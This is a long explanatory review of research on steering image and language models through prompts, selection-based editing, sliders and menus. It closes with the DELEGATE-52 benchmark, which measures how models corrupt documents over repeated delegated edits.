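| Rewriting prompts | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing, random steps | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing, trained steps | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

With trained steps, the gain was 2.1 times as large as the gain from rewriting prompts on ordinary captions, and 2.5 times as large on tiles. The NeurIPS abstract attributes a more than twofold improvement to "simple image-based steering mechanisms" and doesn't mention reinforcement learning. But in the preprint's figures, choosing with random steps gives less than twice the gain from rewriting prompts.

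Doubling the gain from prompting is also a modest improvement, because that gain was only 0.025 after the first picture, with a large standard error of 0.010. DreamSim was used both to guide the training and to score the test, so the trained system may have benefited from being trained on the measure used to test it. In the main study, people rewriting prompts for newer models gained 0.056 over five attempts, about as much as the trained system gained for the same kind of target on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two studies weren't designed to be compared, but their similar gains leave open whether choosing among images would still beat prompting on a model that follows prompts better.

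*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* gives further evidence that prompts can elicit only part of what an image model can produce. It describes experiments with deliberately flawed training data, in which some concepts were rare, missing from the captions or always paired with another concept. As the data got worse, prompts quickly stopped producing the affected concepts, but adjusting the model's internal representation often still produced them. A user who could only write prompts would conclude that the model couldn't draw those concepts, mistaking a steerability gap for a producibility gap.

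### Whether copying is a fair test

People seldom use a generative model to copy a picture they already have. The illustrator would be happy with many different foxes, and might drop the wheelbarrow if the model produced something better. A copying test counts every departure from the target as a loss, even those a real user wouldn't mind or might prefer, so it probably overstates how often people are dissatisfied in ordinary use.

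In another respect, copying is easier than ordinary use. Participants can see the target from the start, so they never face the gulf of envisioning and can check each result against the target, whereas the illustrator has to work out what she wants while she is prompting. These two differences have opposite effects and nobody has measured their sizes, so the 60% figure cannot be used to estimate how often real users fail.

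The test is better suited to comparing interfaces, since everyone can work towards the same kind of target with the same model. But choosing the closer of two pictures is simple when the target is in front of you. Someone with a half-formed goal might follow a series of attractive variations to a picture that doesn't suit the book it's meant for. A fair trial of suggested images would also include people with their own goals and ask them, perhaps a week later, whether they had used the result.

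The main study also tested only steering by text prompt, which Vafa and colleagues chose because it was the most common method. They left out inpainting, in which the user marks a region and the model repaints only that part. A participant whose image had the right fox but the wrong wheelbarrow had to write a new prompt, which might also change the fox. The poor results therefore apply to paid crowdworkers rewriting prompts in short sessions, not to every way of controlling an image model.

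### Newer models

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. No published study appears to have repeated the reproduction test on models released in 2026, so the test's percentages may not describe current systems.

The older results are a mixed guide to what a repeat would find. Larger models did only marginally better than smaller ones from the same family, but DALL-E 3 had an average DreamSim score of 0.62, compared with 0.52 for DALL-E 2. Even this comparison is imperfect, because each model generated its own targets, and users have a harder task when a model draws richer scenes.

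People also change how they write prompts when the model improves. In an experiment described in a summary of *As generative models improve, people adapt their prompts*, participants copied target images with DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3. People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer, even though they didn't know which model they had. About half of DALL-E 3's modest advantage came from the model itself and half from these changes in prompting. Researchers who reran old prompts on a 2026 model would therefore miss part of the improvement, so they would need new participants to measure all of it.

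### Controllable sets

Tests with hundreds of participants are slow to repeat for each new model. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that needs no participants. It analyses conversations with a model using control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs change the behaviour of a system such as a robot.

Cheng and colleagues use text length as their running example. A user asks for a string of five characters, and the model returns one with eight. The user points this out, and the model replies "Cake", which has four. After another correction, it replies "Cakes". They ask which lengths a user could get this way, and whether those lengths depend on how the conversation began.

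The reachable set contains every result that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given opening. For an opening *x*₀, a set of permitted inputs *U* and a conversation of *t* turns, it is:

*R*(*x*₀, *U*, *t*) = {*y* : some inputs *u*₀, …, *u*ₜ₋₁ from *U* give the result *y* at turn *t*}

A model is controllable over a set of results if users can reach exactly those results from every opening. Because this requirement is strict, Cheng and colleagues also define a looser version, the α-controllable set, which contains the results that users can reach from at least a share 1 − α of openings. In their example, a conversation opens with nothing, "Hi", "Hello" or "Hey", and the user may ask for any length from 1 to 10. If only the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 can be reached from at least three of the four openings, then the α-controllable set for α = 0.25 is {2, 3, 5, 8}, and a user who wants a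 length of 7 can't reliably get it.

Nobody can try every possible conversation, so the method samples them at random and records the results. It ignores any result whose probability is below a threshold *p*. To find all the others with confidence 1 − δ, when there are *N* possible results, the number of samples *m* has to satisfy:

*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*))

With ten possible lengths, 104 conversations are enough to be 95% confident of seeing every length that has at least a 5% probability. The chance of missing a length with a 5% probability is 0.95 for one conversation and 0.95ᵐ for *m* of them. The chance of missing at least one such length is therefore at most 10 × 0.95ᵐ, which first drops below 5% when *m* is 104. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the model works, so anyone who can send the model prompts can run the test. For properties on a continuous scale,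 such as formality, the method first divides the scale into bins and accepts a near match.

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to language and image models and found that the models were rarely controllable, even on simple tasks. Results varied widely between models and tasks, and the researchers describe controllability as "surprisingly fragile". A good result for text length is therefore no reason to expect a good result for formality or for the number of cars in a picture.

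A model that can produce a result may still fail to produce it on request. For example, a model might return eight characters whenever the user asks for five, and five whenever the user asks for eight. Both lengths are reachable, but most users would find the model frustrating. Cheng and colleagues treat reachability as separate from calibration, which requires the result to follow directly from the request. They also don't address how a user should choose inputs. Their method can identify results that are effectively out of reach with a given set of prompts, regardless of who the user is, but it can't predict how many people would find the prompts that do work. It also applies only to properties that a program can measure, which excludes whether a toast is funny or a fox looks asleep.

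## Pointing, selecting and sliders instead of longer prompts

Many people in Vafa and colleagues' picture experiment described their target well but still got something else, and they could only respond by writing another prompt. As alternatives, designers have let users point at the particular sentence or shape they want to change, or move a slider to adjust a quality such as formality, which has no single place in a text. Pointing can stop a model from changing the rest of a document, but the text sliders researchers have built so far regenerate the whole text.

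### Selecting the words to change

DirectGPT, the 2024 prototype by Masson and colleagues, keeps the current text, code or picture in a fixed place on the screen, next to a prompt box. One of their examples uses a passage from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which a writer wants to describe the White Rabbit's tail. The edit takes four steps:

1. The writer selects "a White Rabbit" and types "add description of its tail". The prompt box shows that the request will apply to the selection.
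2. The software copies the passage and puts a blank in place of the selected words.
3. It sends the model the passage with the blank, the missing words and the instruction, and asks only for new words to fill the blank.
4. The model returns "a White Rabbit with a fluffy, cotton-like tail", and the software inserts this into the original passage.

The model reads the whole passage but rewrites only the selection, so it can't alter anything else. If the tenant with the broken boiler had selected her deadline sentence in DirectGPT, the "three written requests" and the line about the photographs would have stayed the same whatever the model returned. In a chatbot, she can only ask the model to leave them unchanged.

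The software controls where the change happens, but not whether the new words are right or fit their surroundings. In Carroll's sentence, the words "with pink eyes" follow the selection, so the edited sentence has a rabbit "with a fluffy, cotton-like tail with pink eyes". A model free to rewrite the whole sentence could have fixed this. Facts can also become inconsistent. If the tenant's new sentence gave a different deadline, an earlier mention of the old one would stay. After a localised edit, users still need to read the words on either side and check anything elsewhere that depends on the change.

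Users can also drag objects into the prompt. For example, they can type "draw a line between this and that", then drop one circle onto "this" and another onto "that". DirectGPT's pictures are vector images, which are code that lists shapes and their positions, so the software gives each shape an identifier and writes the identifiers into the prompt. When the user drags in words from a text, the software puts numbered markers around them in a copy of the passage and refers to the numbers. The identifiers and markers specify which circle, or which occurrence of a word such as "suddenly", the user means.

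However, dragging a word or object into the prompt doesn't confine the edit to it. The model returns the entire text or picture, and for text the software merely adds an instruction to keep the rest identical. Selecting a word does protect the rest of the document, although the two actions seem similar. The animation can also mislead users, because objects in the prompt pulse while the model works. After "turn all circles blue except this one", the pulsing circle is the one that should stay unchanged.

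Selecting an object separates it from the action, so the software can save the action and reuse it on other objects. After a user selects a word and types "synonym", a "synonym" button appears in a toolbar, and the user can click it and then click other words to change them too. A button labelled "draw a line from ? to ?" takes two locations. The undo button reverses a whole operation, so one click restores five words that changed together.

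### DirectGPT compared with a chat window

Masson and colleagues compared DirectGPT with a replica of ChatGPT in a study with 12 people, all of whom had programming experience and had used ChatGPT before. Both interfaces used gpt-3.5-turbo, which newer models have long surpassed. Participants edited passages of about 250 words from two novels, short JavaScript functions, and simple drawings of a flower and a smiley face. They had three minutes for each task.

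Tasks took an average of 56 seconds with DirectGPT and 1 minute 57 seconds in the chat window. Participants wrote about half as many prompts with DirectGPT (1.9 per task instead of 3.7), and the researchers report that these were 72% shorter. The difference in speed would probably have been larger without the time limit, which participants reached in 35% of chat tasks and only 8% of DirectGPT tasks.

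Some of the words participants saved by using DirectGPT were pleasantries. Eight participants wrote to the chat window as they would to a person (for example, "Awesome. You forgot the hands though."), but none of them did so in DirectGPT.

The researchers also report that participants were 25% more successful. This figure seems to come from the participants' own ratings of how close they got to the target, which averaged 4.84 out of 5 with DirectGPT and 3.89 with chat. The advantage varied with the material:

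| Material | Time saved per task | Fewer prompts per task | Gain in closeness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 78 seconds | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Vector images | 34 seconds | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Code | 27 seconds | 1.1 | 0.1 (not significant) |

Participants' comments suggest that pointing helps most when an object is hard to name, which would explain why code benefited least. The parts of code have names and an order, so "the first inner for loop" identifies one of them exactly. In prose, people can refer only to paragraphs, sentences and occurrences of words, which one participant called "horrible" to talk about. In the picture tasks, some people using the chat window worked around this by asking the model to label the shapes and then using the labels.

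How much of the document has to change also matters. Three of the four tasks for each kind of material were local, such as replacing five words with synonyms or colouring three shapes. The fourth was global: putting the whole passage into the future tense, translating the function into Python or turning the picture upside down. Participants did the global tasks without selecting anything. The overall averages therefore mainly describe local editing. Someone who wants a whole chapter in the future tense has little use for selection and must check the whole chapter afterwards with either interface.

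Participants also knew in advance what to change. The instructions marked the relevant words in yellow or showed the picture to reproduce, and the researchers had chosen tasks that the model could do if prompted correctly. The study therefore measures how quickly people can make changes that someone else has chosen. It doesn't show whether DirectGPT helps people find weak sentences in their own letters or produce better letters. Masson and colleagues acknowledge that people without a specific target might not benefit.

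Participants' own ratings of closeness are also a poor measure of unrequested changes, since anyone who missed such a change would not have lowered their rating for it. One participant said it was "basically impossible" to check whether an edit made through the chat window had changed only the right thing.

The gap in speed might be smaller today, because a newer model would probably misinterpret fewer requests. When some participants asked gpt-3.5-turbo to remove the smiley face's nose, it often removed the eyes as well. But a better model wouldn't make an awkward object easier to describe. Masson and colleagues cite older experiments in which users preferred to combine speech with gestures even though a hidden person, acting as the computer, understood their commands. The software also blocks changes outside the selection, whichever model is used.

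### Regions and points in images

A photograph has no separate words or shapes to select, so image editors let the user paint over an area, called a mask. This method is called inpainting, and Vafa and colleagues left it out of their tests. Software can enforce the boundary much as DirectGPT does, by taking new pixels only from inside the mask and keeping the original ones everywhere else. Adobe Photoshop's Generative Fill, for example, works on a selected region and puts the result on a separate layer above the original picture. If a product only gives the model the mask as a hint, the model can also change the background, even though the brush may look the same to the user.

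Enforced masks have the same weakness as enforced text selections. If the illustrator from the previous section masks the wheelbarrow and asks for a smaller one, the old wheelbarrow's shadow may lie outside the mask and stay on the grass. She would have to mask the shadow too, which means working out in advance what else the change affects.

Masks show where to make a change, but the user usually still describes the change in words. *PolyGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions two research systems that let users show the change itself. In EditGAN, users edit a map that divides the picture into parts, such as the eyes and hair of a face. In DragGAN, they mark a point and drag it to where it should go. Dragging the fox's nose down towards its paws could be quicker than describing the angle of its head. But the drag specifies only where that point should end up, so the model has to determine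 how the neck and shoulders follow.

### Where a slider for a quality comes from

Formality and warmth are harder to point at because they depend on the whole text. People usually ask for them with words such as "slightly" or "much more", which are difficult to calibrate. In a study of sliders, one participant tried to halve a text with a prompt and got one that was 80% shorter. A slider lets the user set the amount without having to describe it in words, but someone or something first has to decide which sliders to offer.

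Controls can come from the user's own prompt. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Malleable Prompting, a technique in which a language model picks out the preferences in a request and turns each into a suitable control. For example, a user might ask for a funny blog post in three paragraphs that compares the price and hardware of two phones and includes a table. "Funny" becomes a slider, the number of paragraphs gets buttons to raise or lower it, the points of comparison become menus, and the table gets an on-off switch. Users can also highlight any other phrase and make a control from it.

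This requires users to put the preference into words or accept one the system suggests. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) instead looks for differences the model already produces. It generates 30 versions of a text from the same prompt and records the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. It averages these numbers for each version, then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. A second language model compares versions from the two ends of each direction and gives that direction a short name. For a message announcing a successful project launch, the system found three directions and named them Formality, Enthusiasm and Tone.

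PolyGandr, a system by Li and colleagues, lets users create sliders from examples instead of names. It displays thousands of generated pictures on a map, with similar ones tending to be close together. The user chooses a picture to change and two contrasting groups of examples, such as younger and older faces. PolyGandr turns the difference between the groups into a direction, and a slider moves the picture along it. As with the suggested images in Vafa and colleagues' experiment, users don't have to describe what they want, but with PolyGandr they can also look for contrasts nobody has suggested.

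### How the sliders act on the model

The simplest way to implement a slider is to write its setting into the prompt, for instance "formality: 2/7". Zhang and colleagues used this as a baseline for their own method, which changes the probabilities from which the model chooses each word. (Models actually choose tokens, which are words or parts of words.) For a possible next word *x*, the method uses the rule:

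log *p*(*x*) = log *p*₀(*x*) + λ[log *p*₁(*x*) − log *p*₀(*x*)]

Here *p*₀ is the word's probability when the prompt doesn't include "funny", *p*₁ is its probability when the prompt does, and λ is the slider setting. Suppose "funny" triples a joking word's probability from 2% to 6%. Setting λ to 0 gives 2%, and setting it to 1 gives 6%. Setting it to 2 applies the tripling twice, which gives 18% before the program rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. The slider runs from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5. Menus and number controls instead replace words in the prompt.

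In a test on 100 writing prompts, another language model rated how strongly the results showed each quality, from 1 to 7. Raising the setting by one point raised the rating by an average of 0.61 with this method and 0.32 with numbers in the prompt. A perfect scale would give 1. The model's ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings, so the exact values are uncertain.

DimSteer changes the model's activations as it writes each word:

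*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖(α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + …)

The vector *h* is a list of numbers from one layer of the model, and ‖*h*‖ is the vector's length. Each *v* is a direction of length 1 for one slider, and each α is a slider setting between −1.5 and 1.5. When every slider is in the middle, nothing changes. At either end, a single slider adds a vector 1.5 times as long as *h*. Mallavarapu and Gu chose the layer after a pilot test in which steering there had a visible effect while the writing stayed fluent and on task.

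PolyGandr works on the list of numbers from which the model generates a picture, which researchers call its latent representation. With *z*₀ for the starting picture and *z*₊ and *z*₋ for the averages of the two groups of examples, the new picture comes from:

*z* = *z*₀ + α(*z*₊ − *z*₋)

The system also shows the pictures for a range of α values, so the user can see where a change starts to go wrong. The user can adjust the direction in a second view, which shows neighbouring examples around a central point. Moving an example closer to that point increases its share in the mixture.

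| | Malleable Prompting | DimSteer | PolyGandr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a control comes from | Phrases in the prompt | Differences among 30 versions of the text | Contrasting examples that the user picks |
| What the slider changes | The probability of each next word | Activations inside the model | The numbers behind the picture |
| What helps the user check it | Highlights on words that the control made more or less likely | Sample text for each end of the slider, and marked changes | Pictures at successive settings |
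| Test with users | 12 people, compared with chat | 16 people, compared with prompting | One expert, no comparison |

### What the user studies found

Zhang and colleagues gave each of their 12 participants a finished email or explanation and asked them to reproduce it, then to revise their version to match a second target and then a third. Participants used Malleable Prompting for one set of targets and a chat interface for the other, both running on the same small model, Qwen3-8B. Participants could not edit the output by hand. The researchers set four preferences for each target in advance, such as a formal tone or a manager as the reader, and scored each result by how many it met.

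Results made with the controls met an average of 3.61 of the four preferences, compared with 3.31 for chat. The gain was statistically significant but small, partly because chat already met most of the preferences. Participants perceived a much larger difference, rating their sense of control at 6.3 out of 7 with the new interface and 4.1 with chat. Sliders made up about half of the controls they created but 86% of the adjustments, so people tended to set a menu or switch once and keep fine-tuning the sliders.

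DimSteer's study measured effort more than accuracy. Sixteen people revised drafts on five topics by writing prompts, and revised the same drafts with sliders. Tasks took an average of 5.7 minutes with prompts and 3.2 with sliders, and the median effort rating fell from 6 out of 7 to 2. Participants made slightly more changes with the sliders, so each change must have taken less time, even though they waited an average of about 15 seconds for a new draft after moving a slider, far from the immediate feedback Shneiderman had in mind.

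Participants felt equally successful with both interfaces, but nobody else rated the finished texts. The study therefore shows that people more easily reached a result they were satisfied with, but not whether the texts were as good.

All 16 participants said the sliders offered qualities they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for them in a prompt. One wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable and recognised the idea in a slider called Dissonance, saying, "I couldn't think of how to describe it." Because this participant already knew what effect they wanted, the slider helped with what Subramonyam and colleagues call the instruction gap. Other participants may have wanted a change only after seeing the slider for it, so it is hard to tell whether they discovered a preference or had one suggested to them.

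Asking a language model for ideas might bring much of the same benefit. In a small additional test, eight people compared the names of DimSteer's sliders with names suggested by GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model. They preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 comparisons. They judged individual suggestions useful at similar rates (81% for DimSteer and 84% for GPT-5.6 Luna), but judged more of DimSteer's both useful and unexpected (29% compared with 17%). The participants saw only names, so the test did not measure how well either set would work as sliders.

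PolyGandr has the least evidence from users. Li and colleagues demonstrated it themselves on faces, cats and chairs, then spent 40 minutes with an engineer who designs structures that unfold from cut metal sheets. The engineer's version mapped geometric shapes and used no generative model. The engineer liked using the map to try very different shapes quickly, but preferred to refine a promising one by moving its corners directly instead of mixing it with its neighbours.

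### When the label is wrong

A slider's name can be wrong or too vague about what the slider will change. For example, the name "Tone" on DimSteer's slider for the launch announcement doesn't indicate which tone is at which end. In an earlier test of the same method, people said in 24% of ratings that the sample texts for the two ends of a direction didn't fit its name. Mallavarapu and Gu's participants gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7, close to neutral, when asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described.

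The system shows sample text for each end of the slider and can mark the changes in the draft. Thirteen of the 16 participants used this marking, and nine kept it on throughout. Moving a slider regenerates the draft and can alter any part of it, so without the marks they would have been in the tenant's position. The tenant would be safer with a slider that changed only a selected sentence. Zhang and colleagues propose combining their controls with DirectGPT-style editing, and one of their participants wanted to select part of the output and have the system suggest a control for it.

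A slider named with a word from the user's own prompt means something to the user, but the model may interpret the word differently. One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study first pushed sliders for complex qualities such as "professional" to the maximum to learn what the scale covered, and the middle settings made sense only after that.

Li and colleagues made an age direction for pictures of faces by contrasting younger and older ones. It worked on both a man and a woman, but near the far end of the slider the woman's face also began to look male, because the direction had picked up gender along with age. After they adjusted the mixture of younger faces in the second view, her face aged and stayed female. A user can see an unwanted change like this at a glance, but a missing sentence about photographs is harder to notice because nothing on the page shows that it is gone.

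### When two sliders interact

Malleable Prompting measures each slider's effect separately and adds the effects together, which can count the same influence twice. Suppose "funny" and "sarcastic" each triple the chance of a certain word. With both sliders at their normal setting, the word becomes nine times as likely. A prompt containing both adjectives might make it only four times as likely, because sarcastic text is often already funny. Users who add a related slider may therefore have to turn the first one down, as the fictional user in Zhang and colleagues' walkthrough does when she adds "sarcastic" to a funny blog post.

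DimSteer's directions are at right angles to each other in the model's activations, so moving along one leaves the position on the others unchanged, but the qualities that readers perceive can still overlap. For an urgent message about a system crash, the sliders were Urgency, Formality and Directness, and a more direct message may well seem less formal and more urgent. To avoid duplicate sliders, the program discards one of any two names that share four letters in a row. This would catch "vivid" and "vividness", but it would also treat "formality" and "informative" as duplicates and miss synonyms that are spelled differently.

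Users also need to know which slider caused a change. For each word, Malleable Prompting compares the probability under the current settings with the probability when one slider is set to zero and the others are unchanged. It highlights the word in green if the slider made it more likely and in red if the slider made it less likely. Zhang and colleagues tested whether these colours predicted what would happen when the slider moved again. The predictions were right for 81% of highlighted words when the same slider moved, but only 61% when a different one did. The figure for words without a highlight was 67%, so the colours are informative, but only to a limited extent. One participant used the colours to discover that asking to emphasise a paper's contributions conflicted with asking for factual accuracy.

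### When no control covers the wish

Sliders aren't suited to requests for particular content, and even for style, automatic discovery misses many of the changes people want. In the earlier test of DimSteer's method, eight people wrote 245 free-form requests for style changes across 20 prompts. About 73% of the discovered directions matched something people had asked for, but on average the directions covered only 44% of the requests.

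DimSteer therefore lets users type the name of a missing quality. The system writes contrasting descriptions, runs the model on both and turns the difference in activations into a new slider. This took an average of 19 seconds. Five of the 16 participants used this option. In Zhang and colleagues' study, five of the 12 participants edited the prompt itself when none of the controls offered what they wanted.

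A PolyGandr mixture always lies somewhere between the neighbouring examples it combines, so users can't reach a chair unlike any of them by moving those examples around. To get one, they have to find other examples or move along a direction that leads out of the group.

These limits may explain why people who found sliders easier didn't all prefer them. Fourteen of DimSteer's 16 participants said the sliders took less effort, but the 16 split evenly on which interface they would use for their own writing. The study exaggerates the conflict between sliders and prompts, because participants were told to rely on the sliders in one condition even though the full system also accepts prompts. Several asked for both. Eight of Zhang and colleagues' participants likewise preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks. A slider is most useful when the content is settled and the writer is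 still deciding how formal or warm it should be.

### Prompts and menus in a 3D city

Pointing isn't always faster than describing. *A Hybrid GUI-LLM Interface Paradigm for 3D Scene Customisation* (Valadez, Avina and Signer, 2026) compares three interfaces for changing a digital model of a Tokyo district with about 15,000 buildings. In the graphical interface, users built rules from menus and text fields to select buildings, such as those over 50 metres tall, and set their appearance. In the prompt interface, users typed a request and a language model, Mistral Small 3.2, wrote the rule. Users could see the rule but could change it only with another prompt. The third interface allowed both.

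Twelve people who were comfortable with computers but didn't often use 3D software completed four tasks with each interface, such as making all school buildings blue. Tasks took an average of 134.5 seconds with prompts, 164.5 with both methods and 202.2 with menus alone. Only the difference between prompts and menus was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

DirectGPT's participants were faster when they could point, but most of their tasks involved a few specific words or shapes. The city tasks involved whole classes of buildings, which are easy to name but tedious to select one by one. The city study's graphical interface was also less direct than DirectGPT, because users filled in forms and had to press a button before the scene changed.

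People may have worked faster with prompts but learned less. Those who began with the prompt interface improved less over the three sessions. Those who began with the graphical interface tended to be better later at recognising when the language model had not done what they expected. Valadez and colleagues recommend introducing new users to the graphical controls first.

Building rules in the graphical interface first may have helped people recognise the model's errors. Someone who has built a rule for schools with more than three floors knows that it needs two conditions, and may notice when the model's version has only one. But Valadez and colleagues call the finding an exploratory trend, and only four people started with each interface. Those who started with the graphical interface also didn't use the language model until their second session, after practising on four tasks, so they may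 have recognised more errors because they knew the city and the tasks better. A larger study could separate the two explanations by having half the participants practise with menus and half practise for the same amount of time with prompts, then showing everyone the same faulty rules.

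## Seeing what an edit changed

Software can confine an edit to selected text, but when a request covers a whole document, the model may change any part of it. Users then have to find the changes before they can judge them.

### Requested, unrequested and visible changes

Suppose the tenant asks a chatbot to extend the deadline in her letter from 14 days to 21. The chatbot does so, but it also replaces "three written requests" with "several requests" and corrects a misspelt street name. Those two changes are unrequested, although she is glad to have the street name right. The chatbot could also have made the requested change incorrectly, for example by writing "31 days".

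Whether a change was requested depends on how people read the request. If a user asks a model to extend the deadline in a letter from two weeks to three, and another sentence says "in two weeks' time", she would want the model to change that too, because otherwise the letter would contradict itself. A workable test is whether the model could have carried out the request properly without making the change. A change to the number of written requests mentioned in the letter would be unrequested, because the model could have extended the deadline without it. The test helps little with a request such as "improve this letter", which permits almost anything.

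An editor that marks changes would show the switch to "several requests". But it would mark the new deadline in the same colours, so she would still have to work out which changes she had asked for.

### Testing models with edits that cancel out

To count unrequested changes, researchers usually need a correct version of each edited document, and experts have to write it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoid this with a benchmark called DELEGATE-52, in which every edit comes with an instruction that reverses it. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation, Hack Club. A test on it has three steps:

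1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, with no record of the first, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them in order of date.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original.

The two instructions cancel out, so a perfect model would return the original ledger. If an amount differs or an entry is missing, the model either made an unrequested change or failed to carry out an instruction. The score can't distinguish these causes or show which of the two edits went wrong.

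Each pair of edits is a round trip. The researchers chained ten of them, or 20 interactions, to imitate a long stretch of delegated work. The model began each round trip with the document it had produced in the last one, and nobody corrected its mistakes. For an original document *s*, the score after *k* interactions is:

RS@*k*(*s*) = sim(*s*, *ŝ*)

Here *ŝ* is the document after *k*/2 round trips, and sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1. The researchers wrote a separate comparison program for each of 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The recipe program weights ingredients at 40%, steps at 40% and tips at 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect.

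The full benchmark has 310 sets of real documents, each with five to ten reversible edits. The documents to edit are a few thousand tokens long, and the model also receives related files that it doesn't need. The table gives results for six of the 19 models. A large failure is a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure by the end |
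|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The best three models lost an average of 25% by the end, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python code was the only domain where most models (17 of the 19) met that standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in 11 of the 52 domains.

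The 25% that the paper describes as corrupted document content comes from a score that depends on how each program weights the parts of a document. One wrong quantity can lower that score more than a page of harmless rewording, so the 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

### How the losses add up

Claude 4.6 Opus scored 94.2% after one round trip and 73.1% after ten. If every later round trip had preserved the same share of what remained, the score after ten would have been about 55% (0.942¹⁰), so the losses slowed down.

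Some of this slowing comes from averaging. If half the documents survive every round trip unharmed and the other half lose 11.6% of what remains each time, the average after one round trip is again 94.2%. After ten, the damaged half is down to 29%, but the average over all the documents is 65%. The real results were similarly uneven, since half of the Claude 4.6 Opus runs had no large failure.

Repetition probably explains more of it. Most documents had fewer than ten edits, so the researchers had to reuse some edits in the later round trips. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 20.5 points in the first five round trips and only 6.4 in the last five. In a separate test on one set of documents per domain, GPT 5.4 finished with 87% when it repeated a single pair of edits ten times, and 67% when the edits varied. A worker who keeps asking for new kinds of edits might therefore see larger losses than the main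 results show if nobody repairs the document along the way.

Short trials don't reliably predict the results of longer ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly the same score after two interactions but ended 16 points apart.

### Large failures and altered content

Average scores declined smoothly, but the losses in individual documents were mostly sudden. Models often completed one round trip almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in the next. These large failures accounted for at least 80% of the total loss for every model. Stronger models had fewer of them, and they occurred later.

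Spot checks of the first edits often miss serious damage that appears later. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 93.5% of runs had no large failure in the first round trip, but 38% had at least one by the tenth.

The researchers also estimated how much of the loss came from missing content and how much from content that was still there but wrong. For each document they counted elements such as ingredients or ledger entries:

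coverage = min(elements afterwards / elements originally, 1)

The loss from deletion is 1 − coverage, and the loss from corruption is coverage minus the score. If a recipe goes from ten ingredients to nine and scores 0.6, its coverage is 0.9, so it loses 0.1 to deletion and 0.3 to corruption. By this measure, deletion caused 70–73% of the total loss for two of the weakest models, but 22–27% for the two Claude 4.6 models.

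The formula somewhat undercounts deletion, because a model that drops one ingredient and invents another leaves the count unchanged. But a second analysis, which labelled individual failures, also found that deletion accounted for only 28–43% of them for every model. People may notice that a document has become shorter, but an altered figure is harder to spot, so the errors that remain in stronger models may take more careful reading to find.

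### Tools, long documents and pictures

In the main test, models had to write out the whole edited document each time, so they could alter any line. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models a basic harness, software that lets a model read files, write files and run code. All four did worse with the harness, by an average of 6 points after 20 interactions, even though a search-and-replace command changes only the text it targets. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT 4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%.

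The models seldom used the tools in a way that would have protected the text. GPT 4.1 edited by running code only 10% of the time and mostly wrote out files itself, as it would have done without tools. GPT 5.4 ran code 45% of the time and lost less of the text. Using tools also made the models process two to five times as much text, which can cause errors. The result comes from a simple harness and is weak evidence about products built to make small, exact replacements.

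Longer documents were damaged more. In five domains, after 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 kept 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% of documents of about 10,000 tokens. Removing the unneeded files also raised the final scores of four GPT models by 3 to 8 points.

Models preserved repetitive, structured files better than ordinary prose. Local changes were also somewhat safer than edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging.

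A small test with six photographs produced much lower scores, and the best image models kept only about 30% after 20 interactions. The scores were low partly because some edits can't be reversed. One edit repainted a photograph in the style of Van Gogh, and no model could recover all the original details from the painting alone.

### How far the benchmark applies

A model that ignored every instruction would get a perfect score, because its documents would never change. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 examine 12,409 editing steps. It judged that models had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of them, and only part in 16.7%. A partial edit is easier to reverse, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

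The method also excludes requests that have no exact reverse. "Make this sentence more polite" has many good answers, and nobody could write one instruction that would turn them all back into the tenant's original wording. DELEGATE-52 therefore measures whether models preserve a document during precise tasks. It doesn't measure how often they make unrequested changes when asked to improve style.

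*RLDE* (2026), which is closer to that kind of work, describes a text-correction system that can use only a limited set of editing operations and is penalized in training for changing the meaning. Its rate of unnecessary edits was 12.4%, compared with 22.1% for GPT-4, but GPT-4 scored slightly higher for overall quality (4.6 out of 5, against 4.4). GPT-4 is too old for its rate to represent current models, but the comparison suggests that limiting edits may slightly lower quality.

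Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) explains the limits of the DELEGATE-52 paper, which had attracted attention. It describes the benchmark as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps, and says that products can reduce the damage with verification, specialised tools and human oversight. That is plausible, but the post gives no measurements of such products.

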